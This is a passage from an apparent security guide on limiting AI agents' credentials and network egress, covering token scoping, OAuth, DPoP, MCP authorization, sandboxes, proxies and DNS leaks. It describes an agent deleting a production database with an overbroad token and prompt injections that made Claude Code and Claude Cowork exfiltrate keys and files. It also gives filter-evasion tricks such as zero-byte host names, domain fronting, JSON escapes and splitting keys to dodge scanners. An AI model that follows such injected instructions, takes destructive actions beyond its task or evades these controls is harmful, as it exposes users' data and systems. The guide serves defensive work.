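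Railway's *Public API* suggests that each of them is partly right. An account token can do whatever its user can do, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one environment of one project, such as staging. An operator can therefore limit which resources a token covers, but the documentation describes no way to limit it to particular actions. If the domains belonged to the live site, even the narrowest token for managing them could presumably have deleted the production volume.

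Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data by April 27, apparently in full. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Railway already delayed dashboard deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them. It now does the same for API deletions and also delays the deletion of backups. It promised to reconsider how it presents the choice of tokens, but in December 2026 its documentation still listed account tokens with the same reach.

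The 48-hour delay doesn't cover every accident. In shkumbin's forum thread *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, a Railway employee refused to restore a project about two and a half months after its deletion. Another customer, docrocket-mad, lost production data to a command run inside the database and asked for the same help as PocketOS in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Someone not identified as staff replied that the volume was intact, so Railway had nothing to undo.

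### Five limits on a token

An issuer can limit which actions a token permits, which resources it covers, which recipient will accept it, how long it lasts and who can use it. These limits would have had different effects if applied to the PocketOS token.

| Limit | The token at PocketOS | A narrower token | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Anything the account could do | Add and remove domains | Yes, but Railway's ordinary tokens have no such limit |
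| Resources | Every project in the account | One environment | Yes, if the environment was staging |
| Recipient | Railway | Railway | No, because the request went to Railway |
| Lifetime | Long | 15 minutes | Almost certainly, because the copy in the file would have expired |
| Holder | Anyone with a copy | A program with a particular private key | Yes, if the agent couldn't use the key |

Someone has to foresee a harmful action to exclude it from a token's permissions. Limiting how long the token lasts and who can use it helps even if the person issuing it has never heard of `volumeDelete`.

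The developer at the online shop can replace her permanent token, which covers all her repositories, with tokens that last one hour. To get them, she registers a GitHub App, which is an identity for a program. She restricts the tokens to `shop/website`, with permission to read issues and to write code and pull requests. The agent can't use them to make the repository public or add an SSH key, because GitHub counts both as administration. But permission to write code also allows merging, so the agent could merge its own pull requests unless the repository requires a review by someone else. The tokens are still bearer tokens, which is one reason to leave them with the broker.

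### Access tokens and refresh tokens

OAuth lets a user grant a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. A service called the authorization server issues the tokens. For example, the company with 20,000 customer tokens could use OAuth to connect its agent to a customer's calendar.

1. The company's program invents a random secret. It sends the customer, Alice, to the authorization server's website with a hash of the secret (a fingerprint from which nobody can work out the original) and a list of the permissions it wants.
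2. Alice logs in there and approves the list.
3. The authorization server sends her browser back to the company's site with a code that works once and expires within minutes.
4. The program sends the code to the authorization server along with the original secret. The server hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash from the first step. Someone who intercepted only the code would fail this check, which has the name PKCE.
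5. The server returns an access token, often good for an hour or less, and usually a refresh token, which may last for months.

The program sends the access token to the calendar with each request. When the token expires, the program exchanges the refresh token for a new access token, so Alice doesn't have to log in again.

The refresh token therefore needs the most protection. An agent that stores a 15-minute access token and a six-month refresh token in the same file is no safer than one with a six-month API key. The refresh token belongs in the vault, and the agent or its broker should receive only access tokens.

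Rotation makes a stolen refresh token less useful. Each time the program uses its refresh token, the authorization server replaces it and cancels the old one. If a thief has already used a copy, the real program will present a cancelled token the next time it refreshes. The server can't determine which of the two is the thief, but the reuse shows that two parties have the same token, so the server can cancel every token descended from it. The server doesn't detect the theft until the real program refreshes, so if an agent runs only once a month, a thief could keep access for weeks.

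Auth0's *API Keys and AI Agents* (2025), a post promoting the company's token vault, shows this in code. The vault stores Google's refresh token, and the application exchanges an Auth0 token for a fresh Google access token. The sample uses the `calendar.events` permission, which lets the agent change and delete events on all the user's calendars, even though Auth0 presents the vault as a source of narrow credentials. Google also offers a read-only version, which is enough for an agent that only checks when someone is free.

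### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

Often a program already has a token but needs a narrower one for a single job. The standard RFC 8693 defines token exchange for this purpose. The program sends the authorization server its current token as the `subject_token`, specifies the permissions and recipient it wants, and gets a new token. It can also send an `actor_token` that identifies the agent, so that the new token identifies both the user and the agent acting for them.

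RFC 8707 adds a `resource` parameter to a token request, containing the web address of the service where the program will use the token. The authorization server writes that address into the token, and other services should refuse the token.

Suppose the company's agent wants to know what Alice is doing on Thursday. Its program exchanges Alice's general token for one that can only read her work calendar, through one MCP server, for 15 minutes. Many authorization servers issue such tokens as JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which have a header, a set of fields and a signature. Decoded, the fields of this invented example would be:

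| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | `https://login.example.com` | Names the authorization server |
| `sub` | `alice` | Names the user |
| `act` | `{"sub": "calendar-agent"}` | Names the agent acting for her |
| `scope` | `events:read` | Limits the actions |
| `authorization_details` | `[{"type": "calendar", "identifier": "work"}]` | Limits the resources |
| `aud` | `https://calendar.example.com/mcp` | Limits the recipient ("audience") |
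| `iat` | `1796472000` | Gives the time of issue: December 5, 2026, 12:00 UTC |
| `exp` | `1796472900` | Limits the lifetime: it ends at 12:15 |
| `cnf` | `{"jkt": "0ZcOCORZ…"}` | Limits the holder, with a hash of the holder's public key |

The signature prevents anyone from changing `events:read` to `events:write`. Anyone who has the token can still decode its fields, so the issuer shouldn't put confidential information in them. The limits also work only if the calendar server checks each field. A server that verifies the signature and the expiry time but ignores `aud` would accept a token issued for another service.

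RFC 8693 lets the authorization server decide what to issue in a token exchange, so a badly configured server could turn a narrow token into a broad one. If the agent passes the job to a second agent, the new token can list both, one nested inside the other. Under the standard, services should base their decisions only on the current actor, and earlier actors are listed just for the record.

### Tying a token to a private key

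If a token has a `cnf` field, the service requires proof that the sender has the matching private key, so the token is no longer a bearer token. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) is one way to provide that proof.

1. The program creates a private key and a public key. When it asks for a token, it also sends the public key and a short statement signed with the private key.
2. The authorization server puts a hash of the public key in the token.
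3. For each request to the calendar, the program signs a new statement that contains the method, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
4. The calendar checks the signature and confirms that the public key matches the hash in the token.

A thief who finds the token in a log can't sign the statement, so the calendar refuses the request. But the statement doesn't cover the request body. On a GraphQL service such as Railway's, where every operation goes to the same address, a thief who captured both a token and a fresh statement could send them with a different operation. The service can prevent this by refusing any unique number it has already received.

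The other method is mutual TLS. Normally only the server presents a certificate when a client opens an encrypted connection. With mutual TLS, the client also presents one and proves that it has the private key. The token contains a hash of the client's certificate. The client doesn't need to sign each request, but an intercepting broker ends the agent's connection and opens its own to the server, so the broker has to hold the client's certificate and key.

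Both methods add little protection if the key is stored beside the token in the sandbox, where a thief can copy both. Keeping the key in a TPM or in the broker prevents copying, but malicious code that can request signatures made with the key could still collect DPoP statements dated an hour ahead and use them after the operator has shut the agent down. The service can prevent this by requiring each statement to include a random number that it recently supplied.

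*Back to the Future*, a NIST post by two of the agency's identity specialists, recommends DPoP as a defense against many kinds of token theft, but an operator can't add it to somebody else's API.

### What MCP requires

The July 28, 2026 version of MCP brought many of these pieces together. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, so the protocol's rules affect many agents.

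Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the rules, which are optional and cover servers that the agent reaches over the web. A server that runs on the user's machine and communicates with the agent through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from the environment, so developers who run such servers still rely on the environment variables described earlier.

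When an agent's program calls a protected MCP server over HTTP without a token, the server refuses and returns the address of a document about how to get one. The server should also list the permissions that the request needs, such as `files:read`. The program uses the document to find the authorization server, and the user logs in and approves access. The program must use PKCE and send the `resource` parameter, even if the authorization server doesn't support that parameter. The MCP server must refuse any token that wasn't issued for it.

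These rules are strict about the recipient and looser about the other limits:

| Limit | What the specification requires |
|---|---|
| Actions | The program should ask only for the permissions it needs; each server defines its own list |
| Resources | Nothing beyond those permissions |
| Recipient | The program must name the server, and the server must check |
| Lifetime | Access tokens should be short-lived; the authorization server must rotate refresh tokens for programs that can't keep a secret of their own |
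| Holder | Ordinary bearer tokens |

The entries on lifetime come from Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), which also notes that naming the recipient helps only if the authorization server supports it. A program can't always tell whether the server does. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2026) proposes that the server return the intended recipient with the token so that the program can confirm it. The proposal was a draft before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, and that version expired in September.

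If an agent tries something its token doesn't allow, the server's response lists the missing permission, and the program should request a new token. According to the Model Context Protocol, the new request should include both the missing permission and all those the program requested before. This keeps the agent from losing access halfway through a job, but an agent that starts with `files:read` and needs `files:write` once will normally keep requesting both. After a week of varied work, its token may be nearly as broad as the API key it replaced. Starting each task with a new, minimal token avoids this.

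In principle, the user has to approve the broader access. But an injected instruction could lead the agent to attempt an action that triggers the request, and the approval page would look legitimate because it comes from the real authorization server. NIST warns that frequent requests train people to click "allow" without thinking, as happened with Claude Code's permission requests.

A server can also fail to list the permissions that a request needs. The program then asks for every permission in the server's public description. That set is meant to be minimal, but if the server's author included every permission, the server will receive tokens that grant all of them.

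*MCP's Auth Hardening*, from the networking company Tigera, points out that agent identity, delegation, audit and decisions about individual requests remain outside the specification. Tigera sells products for some of this, but the specification supports the claim.

### Why a server must not pass on a client's token

Many MCP servers are thin layers over another company's API. When Alice's agent calls the calendar's MCP server, the server has to call the calendar company's API. MCP forbids the server from forwarding the token that the agent sent, though its author may want to because it saves work and Alice has already approved the agent.

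The token would have to be valid at both the MCP server and the calendar company. Anyone who ran the MCP server or broke into it could then take any customer's token and use it directly at the calendar company, bypassing the MCP server's limits. They could also use it at any other service that accepted it. Restricting each token to one recipient prevents this, because the calendar company would reject a token issued for the MCP server.

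Forwarding tokens also makes requests harder to trace. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that the calendar company's logs may attribute a request to the wrong source, and the MCP server may be unable to tell its clients apart because it can't necessarily read tokens that someone else issued. If the server forwards tokens without checking them, someone with a stolen token can send requests that appear to come from the server.

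Instead, the MCP server should accept a token meant for itself and obtain a separate one for the calendar company, either through its own OAuth connection or by token exchange if both services trust the same authorization server. The drawback is that the MCP server now holds a calendar token for every customer, so its operator should protect it as they would a broker.

### Credentials that the platform issues on demand

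With workload identity, the platform that runs a program confirms the program's identity. For example, when an automated job runs on GitHub's build machines, GitHub signs a token that names the repository, the branch and the workflow. The job sends this token to AWS, which verifies the signature, checks the names against a rule the customer wrote, and returns cloud credentials that last an hour by default and can last as little as 15 minutes.

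If the customer's rule requires a valid GitHub signature but doesn't specify the repository, anyone with a GitHub account can start a job and get the credentials. The rule should name the repository and, for powerful credentials, the branch too.

Companies that run their own servers can get something similar from SPIFFE, an open standard that gives each program a name such as `spiffe://shop.example/bug-fixer`. A small service on each machine checks details of a running program, such as its user account and the container it came from, and gives it a short-lived certificate for its name. The program can use the certificate for mutual TLS, which also ties its tokens to a key.

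Databases usually predate all this and expect a username and password, but a secrets manager such as HashiCorp Vault can create these when an agent needs them:

1. The agent's program proves its identity to the vault and asks for access to the shop's orders.
2. The vault logs in to the database with its own administrative account and creates a user with a random name, a random password and a 15-minute limit. It lets this user read the orders table and nothing else.
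3. The program, or preferably a broker, connects with that password.
4. When the time is up, the vault deletes the user.

This would have made the leak in the shop developer's saved approvals almost harmless. Claude Code would still have written the password to the settings file, but the password would have expired before she committed the file to the repository. The leaked database passwords that Apiiro found would have lost most of their value for the same reason. The database's log also shows which run did what, because each run of the agent has its own database user.

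This approach has two drawbacks. In the PostgreSQL database, an expired password prevents new logins but doesn't close connections that are already open, so the vault has to close those too. The vault's administrative account can create users with any permissions, which makes it a more valuable target than the password it replaced.

A short lifetime also doesn't make up for broad permissions. The command that destroyed docrocket-mad's data takes a moment, so a database user that can delete tables and expires in 15 minutes can run it as easily as a permanent user can.

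### Acting as the user or as itself

An agent can use its user's identity or have its own. Using the user's identity is easier, and most agents on laptops do this. For example, once Alice logs in, the agent can open whatever she can. Its actions appear in the logs under her name, so nobody can tell later whether she or the agent deleted a file. Revoking the agent's access may also revoke Alice's.

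An agent with its own identity has its own permissions and log entries, and the operator can suspend it without suspending anything else. But if several people share the agent, the confused deputy problem arises again. For example, a company assistant might be able to read every personnel file because the head of human resources needs it to. When a trainee asks what his manager earns, the file service checks the assistant's permissions rather than the trainee's, so he gets an answer he couldn't have looked up himself.

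For most shared agents, it is best to require that both the user and the agent have permission for an action. The token names both, as in the `sub` and `act` fields above, so the service can check each one. It rejects the trainee's request because the trainee lacks permission, and it rejects an attempt to delete the files because the assistant can only read them. NIST similarly recommends that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. For an agent that runs overnight without a particular user, its own identity is the only sensible choice.

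Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, takes a middle course. The user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, and the virtual machine that runs the agent's code gets a token with reduced permissions for that session only. If a session goes wrong, Anthropic can revoke its token, and the user can stay logged in and start another session. Anthropic treats the wider question as open and expects that the answer may be a blend of the two approaches.

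Issuing narrow tokens is harder for consumer services. A shop's website can't easily tell a customer from the customer's agent if both log in with the same password. NIST says work on separate login credentials for agents is at an early stage, and it expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is just as easy.

There is no finished standard for agent identity that an operator could simply adopt. In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked how existing standards could apply to agents and whether to build a demonstration. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a talk in November, reports more than 600 formal responses and a planned demonstration project. NIST has published a summary of the comments, but the current page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity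 and Authorization*, still lists a draft project description as future work. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, which the page uses where the paper had "AI".)

The IETF has several relevant projects, of which NIST singles out these:

- **Rich Authorization Requests** let a program ask for something as specific as "read this one calendar". The standard is finished, and the `authorization_details` field in the example token comes from it.
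- **Transaction Tokens** would carry the details of the original request along a chain of services or agents, so that each link can have less authority than the one before.
- **The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant** would let a company's login system vouch for an employee to another application, so that the agent gets a token without a separate approval page for each service.
- **WIMSE** extends workload identity across systems that different organizations run.

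Operators can now safely build on OAuth, token exchange and SPIFFE, which are established. Making a system depend on the details of a draft specification would be unwise.

### What a short lifetime is worth

If a thief copies a key at a random moment in its lifetime and nobody notices, the thief can use it for half that lifetime on average. That is 45 days for a 90-day key and 7.5 minutes for a 15-minute token.

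Short lifetimes matter most for secrets that leak into places where thieves find them later. If an agent gets a new token every 15 minutes for 90 days and a careless script logs each one, the log will contain 8,640 tokens, of which at most one still works. Dragos found that attackers tested some of the keys they stole from model providers within hours, but 15-minute tokens would have expired by then. Thieves have much longer to use permanent keys, as Truffle Security's retest of leaked AWS keys showed.

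The average is misleading if the attacker is quick. If a token has a lifetime *L* and an attack takes a time *d*, the chance that a stolen token will last long enough for the attack is 1 − *d*/*L*, or zero if *d* is greater than *L*.

| Time the attack takes | 90-day key | 15-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 99.9999% | 99% |
| 5 minutes | 99.996% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 99.95% | 0% |
| 1 day | 98.9% | 0% |

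The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. If the agent had received a fresh 15-minute token with the same permissions, the token would have expired in time to stop the deletion only about once in a hundred tries. A 15-minute limit would have helped at PocketOS only because the token had been sitting in a file, so it would have expired before the agent used it.

A short lifetime also does little against an attacker who stays inside the agent. Whenever a token expires, the agent's program gets a new one, and the attacker can use that too. An attacker who stayed for three days would have the use of 288 tokens. On average, the attacker has access for the length of the stay plus *L*/2, which is 48 days with the 90-day key and three days and 7.5 minutes with the short token. The short token is still better, but by a factor of 16 instead of 8,640, and most of the remaining access time depends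 on how soon somebody notices the attacker.

The operator can at least limit renewal. If the authorization server ties each token to a task and stops issuing new ones for that task after an hour, an attacker who gets into the task has access for at most an hour, unless the next task reads the same poisoned file. For particularly harmful actions, such as deleting a database, a token that works only once is better than one that works for 15 minutes.

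If the company with 20,000 customers renewed each customer's token every 15 minutes, it would have to issue about 22 tokens a second, or 1.9 million a day. An ordinary server could handle that easily. But if the server fails, every agent will stop within 15 minutes, whereas agents with permanent keys would keep working. A lifetime of one hour is a reasonable compromise for most work, though shorter lifetimes make sense for tokens that can move money or change production systems.

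### When the service offers only broad permissions

Many services offer nothing narrower than "everything this account can do". The operator then has to create the limits elsewhere.

A separate account is often the simplest way to limit what a token can do. If a token inherits all its user's rights, the operator can create a user with very few rights and issue the token from that user. If a service gives every member of an account the same rights, the operator can keep production in one account and everything else in another, so that the agent working on staging has no access to a production token. This is less convenient and sometimes requires a second subscription.

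If a service doesn't limit which actions a token allows, a broker can. For a PocketOS-style token, the broker would allow only the operations that add and remove domains. Railway's API uses GraphQL, so the broker has to read the body of each request. Searching the body for the word `volumeDelete` isn't enough, because the body is JSON, which allows a letter to be written as a numeric code. Railway would read `\u0076olumeDelete` as `volumeDelete`, but the search would miss it. The broker should parse the whole request, list every operation in it and refuse the request if any operation isn't on the approved list.

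It is safer still if the agent doesn't write the request. The operator can store two request templates in the broker, one for adding a domain and one for removing it, and let the agent supply only the domain name. The broker checks that the name is valid and belongs to the company, then fills it in. The operator has to write a template for each new kind of operation, which becomes tedious as the number of operations grows.

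The broker's rule does not restrict copies of the token stored elsewhere. If PocketOS had put such a broker in front of Railway but left the old token in its file, the agent could have found the file and called Railway directly. The operator should create a new token for the broker and revoke the old one, because nobody can be sure they have found every copy.

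## Controlling where the agent can send data

The operator also has to limit where an overlooked copy of a token could go. Traffic that leaves the sandbox is called egress, and engineers usually control it with an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or requests. The operator first chooses a sandbox, then removes its direct route to the internet, forces its traffic through a proxy that can't be changed from inside the sandbox, refuses all traffic by default, and finally allows what the task needs.

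### Choosing a sandbox

In an operating-system sandbox, the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, restricts what an ordinary process can do. Claude Code uses Seatbelt for this on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux. A container has its own files and process list but shares the machine's kernel. gVisor puts a second, smaller kernel between the container and the machine's kernel. A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor.

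These barriers differ most once an attacker gains root, the account with full control of a system.

| Sandbox | Start-up | If the agent gains root |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Almost instant | Root on the machine itself can remove every limit |
| Container | Usually under a second | Limits set outside hold, but one flaw in the shared kernel can open the whole machine |
| gVisor | Similar, with slower file and network operations | The attacker still has to break gVisor before reaching the real kernel |
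| Virtual machine | Several seconds; less for lightweight "microVMs" | The attacker controls everything inside, but limits on the host hold unless the hypervisor has a flaw |

Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms for Claude Cowork, which runs the agent's code in a virtual machine. Only the two outside the virtual machine's own kernel would still work against code that had gained root access inside it. A firewall rule inside the sandbox therefore gives much less protection than the same rule on the host.

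A virtual machine has other drawbacks besides its start-up time. In the first version of Cowork, any failure at startup made the whole product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. Companies also found that their endpoint security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

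The operating-system sandbox has the least overhead of the options, and it reduced permission requests in Claude Code by 84%. But Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes defaults that a developer should change. By default, sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder, but they can read almost the entire computer, including `~/.aws`. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it, unless `failIfUnavailable` is on. If the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude may ask to run it outside the sandbox, unless `allowUnsandboxedCommands` is set to false. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, while the built-in file tools rely on permissions.

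This sandbox is reasonable for a developer who works on her own code and watches the agent, as long as she blocks its access to her home folder. An agent that executes strangers' code overnight should run inside gVisor or a virtual machine.

### Removing the direct route

None of these sandboxes limits network access on its own. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, points out that hostile code doesn't need to escape a virtual machine if it can upload everything it can read. A proxy setting doesn't prevent this, because code can ignore the setting, as simedw showed.

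The sandbox must therefore have no other way out. In Claude Code's sandbox, the only connection is a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine, which leads to a proxy that Anthropic runs outside the sandbox. At Vercel, the hosting company where Tuttle works, the host machine redirects every outgoing TCP connection and name lookup to a firewall outside the microVM, so programs work without being configured to use it.

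Anthropic's Managed Agents combine three network barriers. The container can't look up domain names, a firewall drops direct connections, and the proxy requires a signed token with every request. In April 2026, Pluto Security tested these barriers from inside the container by removing the proxy settings, trying raw connections and trying the cloud provider's metadata address. None of these attempts worked. The testers also found that the agent's code runs as root, which matters little because gVisor and the network controls don't depend on which account the code uses.

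The proxy itself can fail. SecurityWeek describes two flaws in Claude Code's proxy, both of which Anthropic has patched. One made the proxy allow all traffic when it was set to block all traffic, and was fixed on November 26, 2025. The researcher Aonan Guan found the other, which involved a zero byte in a host name. Many programs treat a zero byte as the end of a piece of text. If the policy allows `*.google.com`, an attacker can write their own host name, a zero byte and then `.google.com`. A filter that reads the whole name approves it, but the software that makes the connection stops at the zero byte and connects to the attacker's host.

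### Refusing first, then allowing

The proxy's list of allowed destinations starts empty, and people are bad at guessing what belongs on it. *Egress Control for AI Agents* recommends running the agent on real tasks while the proxy only records destinations, then turning the record into rules and enforcing them. The proxy blocks nothing while recording, so the operator should use trusted tasks and test credentials. A person should also read the record before approving it. Otherwise, if a package quietly connects to its author's server, that address will be approved with the rest. The guide also advises keeping the list in version control, where a colleague reviews each new entry.

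Network access can also be reduced as the job proceeds. An agent often needs package registries only during setup, and Tuttle recommends removing access to them before generated code runs. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex in the cloud can use the network during setup, and the agent then works offline by default. Codex also removes the configured secrets before the agent starts, which protects them from the agent. However, a malicious package's installation script could still steal them during setup, when both the secrets and the network are available.

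Some systems also check which program is making the connection. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces default-deny networking* describes OpenShell, which allows a connection only if the host, port and program all match a rule. The operator can let git connect to GitHub but block a script from doing so. The script could still run git, so this is a useful extra check but not a security boundary.

MCP servers need their own network rules. They usually run as separate programs and make their own connections, so restrictions on the agent's network access don't cover them. In Cowork, for example, local MCP servers run outside the virtual machine. Each server's list of allowed destinations can be very short. A server for one calendar service, for instance, needs to reach only that service.

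### What a filter can read in encrypted traffic

The rules can refer to network addresses, host names or whole requests, and encryption hides most of a request from the first two.

| Filter | What it can read in an HTTPS request | What it can't distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Address, port, amount of data | Sites that share an address |
| Host name | The above, and the name the program gives when it connects | Accounts, repositories and folders on the same host |
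| Full request | Everything, after the broker's TLS interception | Ordinary text and stolen data that resembles it |

Filtering by IP address works for any protocol, so it suits allowing access to a database at a fixed address or blocking private address ranges. It is a poor way to allow access to a cloud service, because the service's addresses change and other customers may share them.

A host-name filter reads the Server Name Indication (SNI), the host name that a program sends unencrypted at the start of a TLS connection. Vercel's firewall checks this name and the address, then passes the encrypted traffic through. It decrypts only traffic to hosts for which the operator has set more detailed rules.

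A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic relies on the site name the program supplies. In domain fronting, an attacker's code names an approved site in the unencrypted part of a request and another site in the encrypted part. If one content delivery network serves both, it may deliver the request to the second site. Several large networks now refuse such mismatches, but Anthropic still warns that the technique may get past Claude Code's built-in proxy, which doesn't decrypt traffic. For anyone who needs a stronger guarantee, Anthropic suggests a custom proxy that does.

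Only a full-request filter can detect whether a request downloads from `shop/website` or uploads to an attacker's repository. However, it has the drawbacks of TLS interception, so a sensible compromise is to filter all traffic by host name and decrypt only traffic to hosts that accept uploads.

### DNS lookups that carry data

A sandbox can leak data through the Domain Name System (DNS) even when every web request fails. DNS turns a name such as `www.example.com` into an address. If the local server doesn't have the address, it forwards the query until it reaches the server responsible for `example.com`. An attacker who owns a domain runs that last server and can read every name that anyone looks up under the domain. Code in the sandbox can therefore send out stolen data by putting it at the front of such a name and looking the name up. The attacker's server can reply with addresses that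 encode commands, making the channel two-way.

Each part of a domain name can have at most 63 characters. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) describes a demonstration that used up to 60 of them for base64-encoded data, which is enough for 45 bytes. An AWS access key and its identifier have 60 characters together, so they can be stolen in two lookups, which would not stand out in a log. A one-megabyte customer list would take about 22,000 lookups, or less than four minutes at 100 a second, and that many would stand out.

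Researchers found this problem in three well-known products within about a year.

| Product | Reported | What was open | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | May 26, 2025 | Lookup commands ran without approval | June 6, 2025 |
| Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter | September 1, 2025 | The "Sandbox" mode could look up any public name | April 15, 2026 |
| ChatGPT's code execution | Before February 20, 2026 | DNS worked although web requests failed | February 20, 2026 |

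The Claude Code flaw was the simplest. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* explains that the program ran some supposedly harmless commands without asking the user, including `ping`, `nslookup`, `host` and `dig`, which all look up domain names. An instruction hidden in a source file made Claude copy a key from the `.env` file into a domain name and look it up. Claude refused when the researcher used a domain known for security testing, but not when he used an ordinary one. NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes the flaw to an overly broad list of safe commands. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.4.

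Amazon took the longest to close the channel. It had advertised the sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access", but the sandbox needed DNS to reach Amazon's S3 storage. Amazon deployed a fix in November 2025 and withdrew it, then decided in December to correct the documentation instead. Unit 42 had separately reported the same problem in November, and Amazon recommended that customers needing full isolation use a private network with a DNS firewall. Amazon closed the channel in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings.

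The delay mattered because the sandbox could often read sensitive data. BeyondTrust found that a default role in Amazon's starter kit gave full access to every secret in the account's Secrets Manager and read access to all its S3 storage. An attacker could have used DNS lookups to steal every secret from a customer who accepted that role and assumed "Sandbox" meant isolated.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) demonstrates the attack on ChatGPT with a customized chatbot that posed as a doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results, and the patient's name and the model's assessment went to the researchers' server. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT answered no. The model apparently worked from the assumption that its environment couldn't send anything, so the answer was useless as a check. OpenAI had already found the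 underlying problem. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone exploited it maliciously.

The general remedy for leaks through DNS is to give the sandbox no DNS. A program that uses a proxy can send it the host name, and the proxy can look up the name after approving it. If programs need DNS, the same allowlist should apply to lookups, as it does at Vercel. Logging lookups helps after a leak but doesn't prevent one.

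### How files left Claude Cowork

An allowlist can also let data out even when it works as intended. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's API, so its proxy allowed `api.anthropic.com`. An outside researcher reported that this access was enough to steal a user's files.

The attack began with a malicious file, in the folder that the user had shared with Cowork, that contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to upload them to Anthropic's Files API, which stores files for later use. The proxy checked the destination and let the requests through. Anthropic's servers accepted the valid key and saved the files in the attacker's account. The attack did not break out of the virtual machine or send data to a server that the allowlist was supposed to block.

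Anthropic says it used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations and now thinks of it as a grant of capabilities. Allowing a domain allows every function the domain offers to anyone, including functions the agent never uses. In this case, one entry meant to let Claude call its model also permitted uploads to any Anthropic account.

The fix was a second proxy that decrypts traffic to the API and passes only requests carrying the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works there. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address. Blocking only the Files API would probably have been weaker, because other functions also accept data and Anthropic may add more.

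Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests from other customers' requests, but root access to the virtual machine generally puts limits inside it at risk. A proxy on the host could apply the same rule if it knew each session's token.

Anthropic also notes that its hypervisor and gVisor have been dependable, but that the proxy it wrote itself failed. Operators who can choose should use an established proxy and write only the rules.

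### Other leaks through permitted hosts

Cowork's problem is common because many services, such as Amazon's S3, let anyone store data under a shared domain. Cursor's cloud agents upload screenshots and logs to one S3 bucket (a storage area with a single owner), and Cursor's *Secrets & Network* tells customers to allow that bucket's exact host. The wildcard `*.s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com` would let the agent reach every bucket in the region, including an attacker's. Even an exact host name may not be enough for Google's `storage.googleapis.com`, because the bucket's name can appear in the URL path, which a host-name filter can't read.

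The sandbox's proxy checks redirects that the agent's own program follows, but not those that an outside service follows. If a permitted service fetches addresses on request, as a link previewer or package cache does, it follows the redirect from its own network, and the address can contain stolen data. A proxy that fetches any address it receives creates the same risk. Aident AI's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* advises making such helpers reject redirects and destinations that the user controls.

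Some agent products fetch pages through the vendor's servers, outside the sandbox's network. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, if the operator of Managed Agents chooses limited networking, the same list of permitted hosts applies to the sandbox and the built-in search and fetch tools, so the sandbox can reach any host added for those tools.

Blocking uploads only partly prevents data theft. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the HTTP methods that normally only retrieve data. This would stop the attack in the guide's example, where a fake bug report includes a command that posts the latest commit to an outside site. But a GET request can carry data in its URL, and a key is short enough to fit, so the setting protects large files better than secrets.

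An agent compromised by prompt injection can leak a customer's details through services built to accept text, for example by putting them in an issue or a chat message. *Egress Control for AI Agents* recommends scanning request bodies for recognizable credentials, long encoded strings and unusual size. This catches accidental leaks and unsophisticated attacks, but an agent can evade it by splitting a key into pieces or spelling it out in words, so scanning shouldn't be the reason to allow a risky service. The guide also advises logging a hash and size for each body instead of the content, because a complete log would contain any confidential data the agent sent.

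### What the main products allow by default

Products differ widely in how much network access they allow by default. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026) reports that Codex on a developer's machine has no network access in its workspace-write mode. GitHub's Agentic Workflows allow access to some basic infrastructure, and *Network Permissions* describes groups of hosts that the workflow author can add or block. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists the default for Claude Code's cloud sessions as "Trusted", a level with about 200 entries.

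| Product | Default while the agent works | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on a laptop, workspace-write mode | No network | *Codex CLI Network Proxy* |
| Codex in the cloud | No internet after setup | OpenAI |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | Only its managed model endpoint | NVIDIA |
| Claude Code on a laptop, with the sandbox on | Asks the user about each new host | Anthropic |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Basic infrastructure | GitHub |
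| Claude Code in the cloud | About 200 listed hosts and wildcards | Anthropic |
| Google Kubernetes Engine's Agent Sandbox | Public internet, but not private networks | Aident AI |
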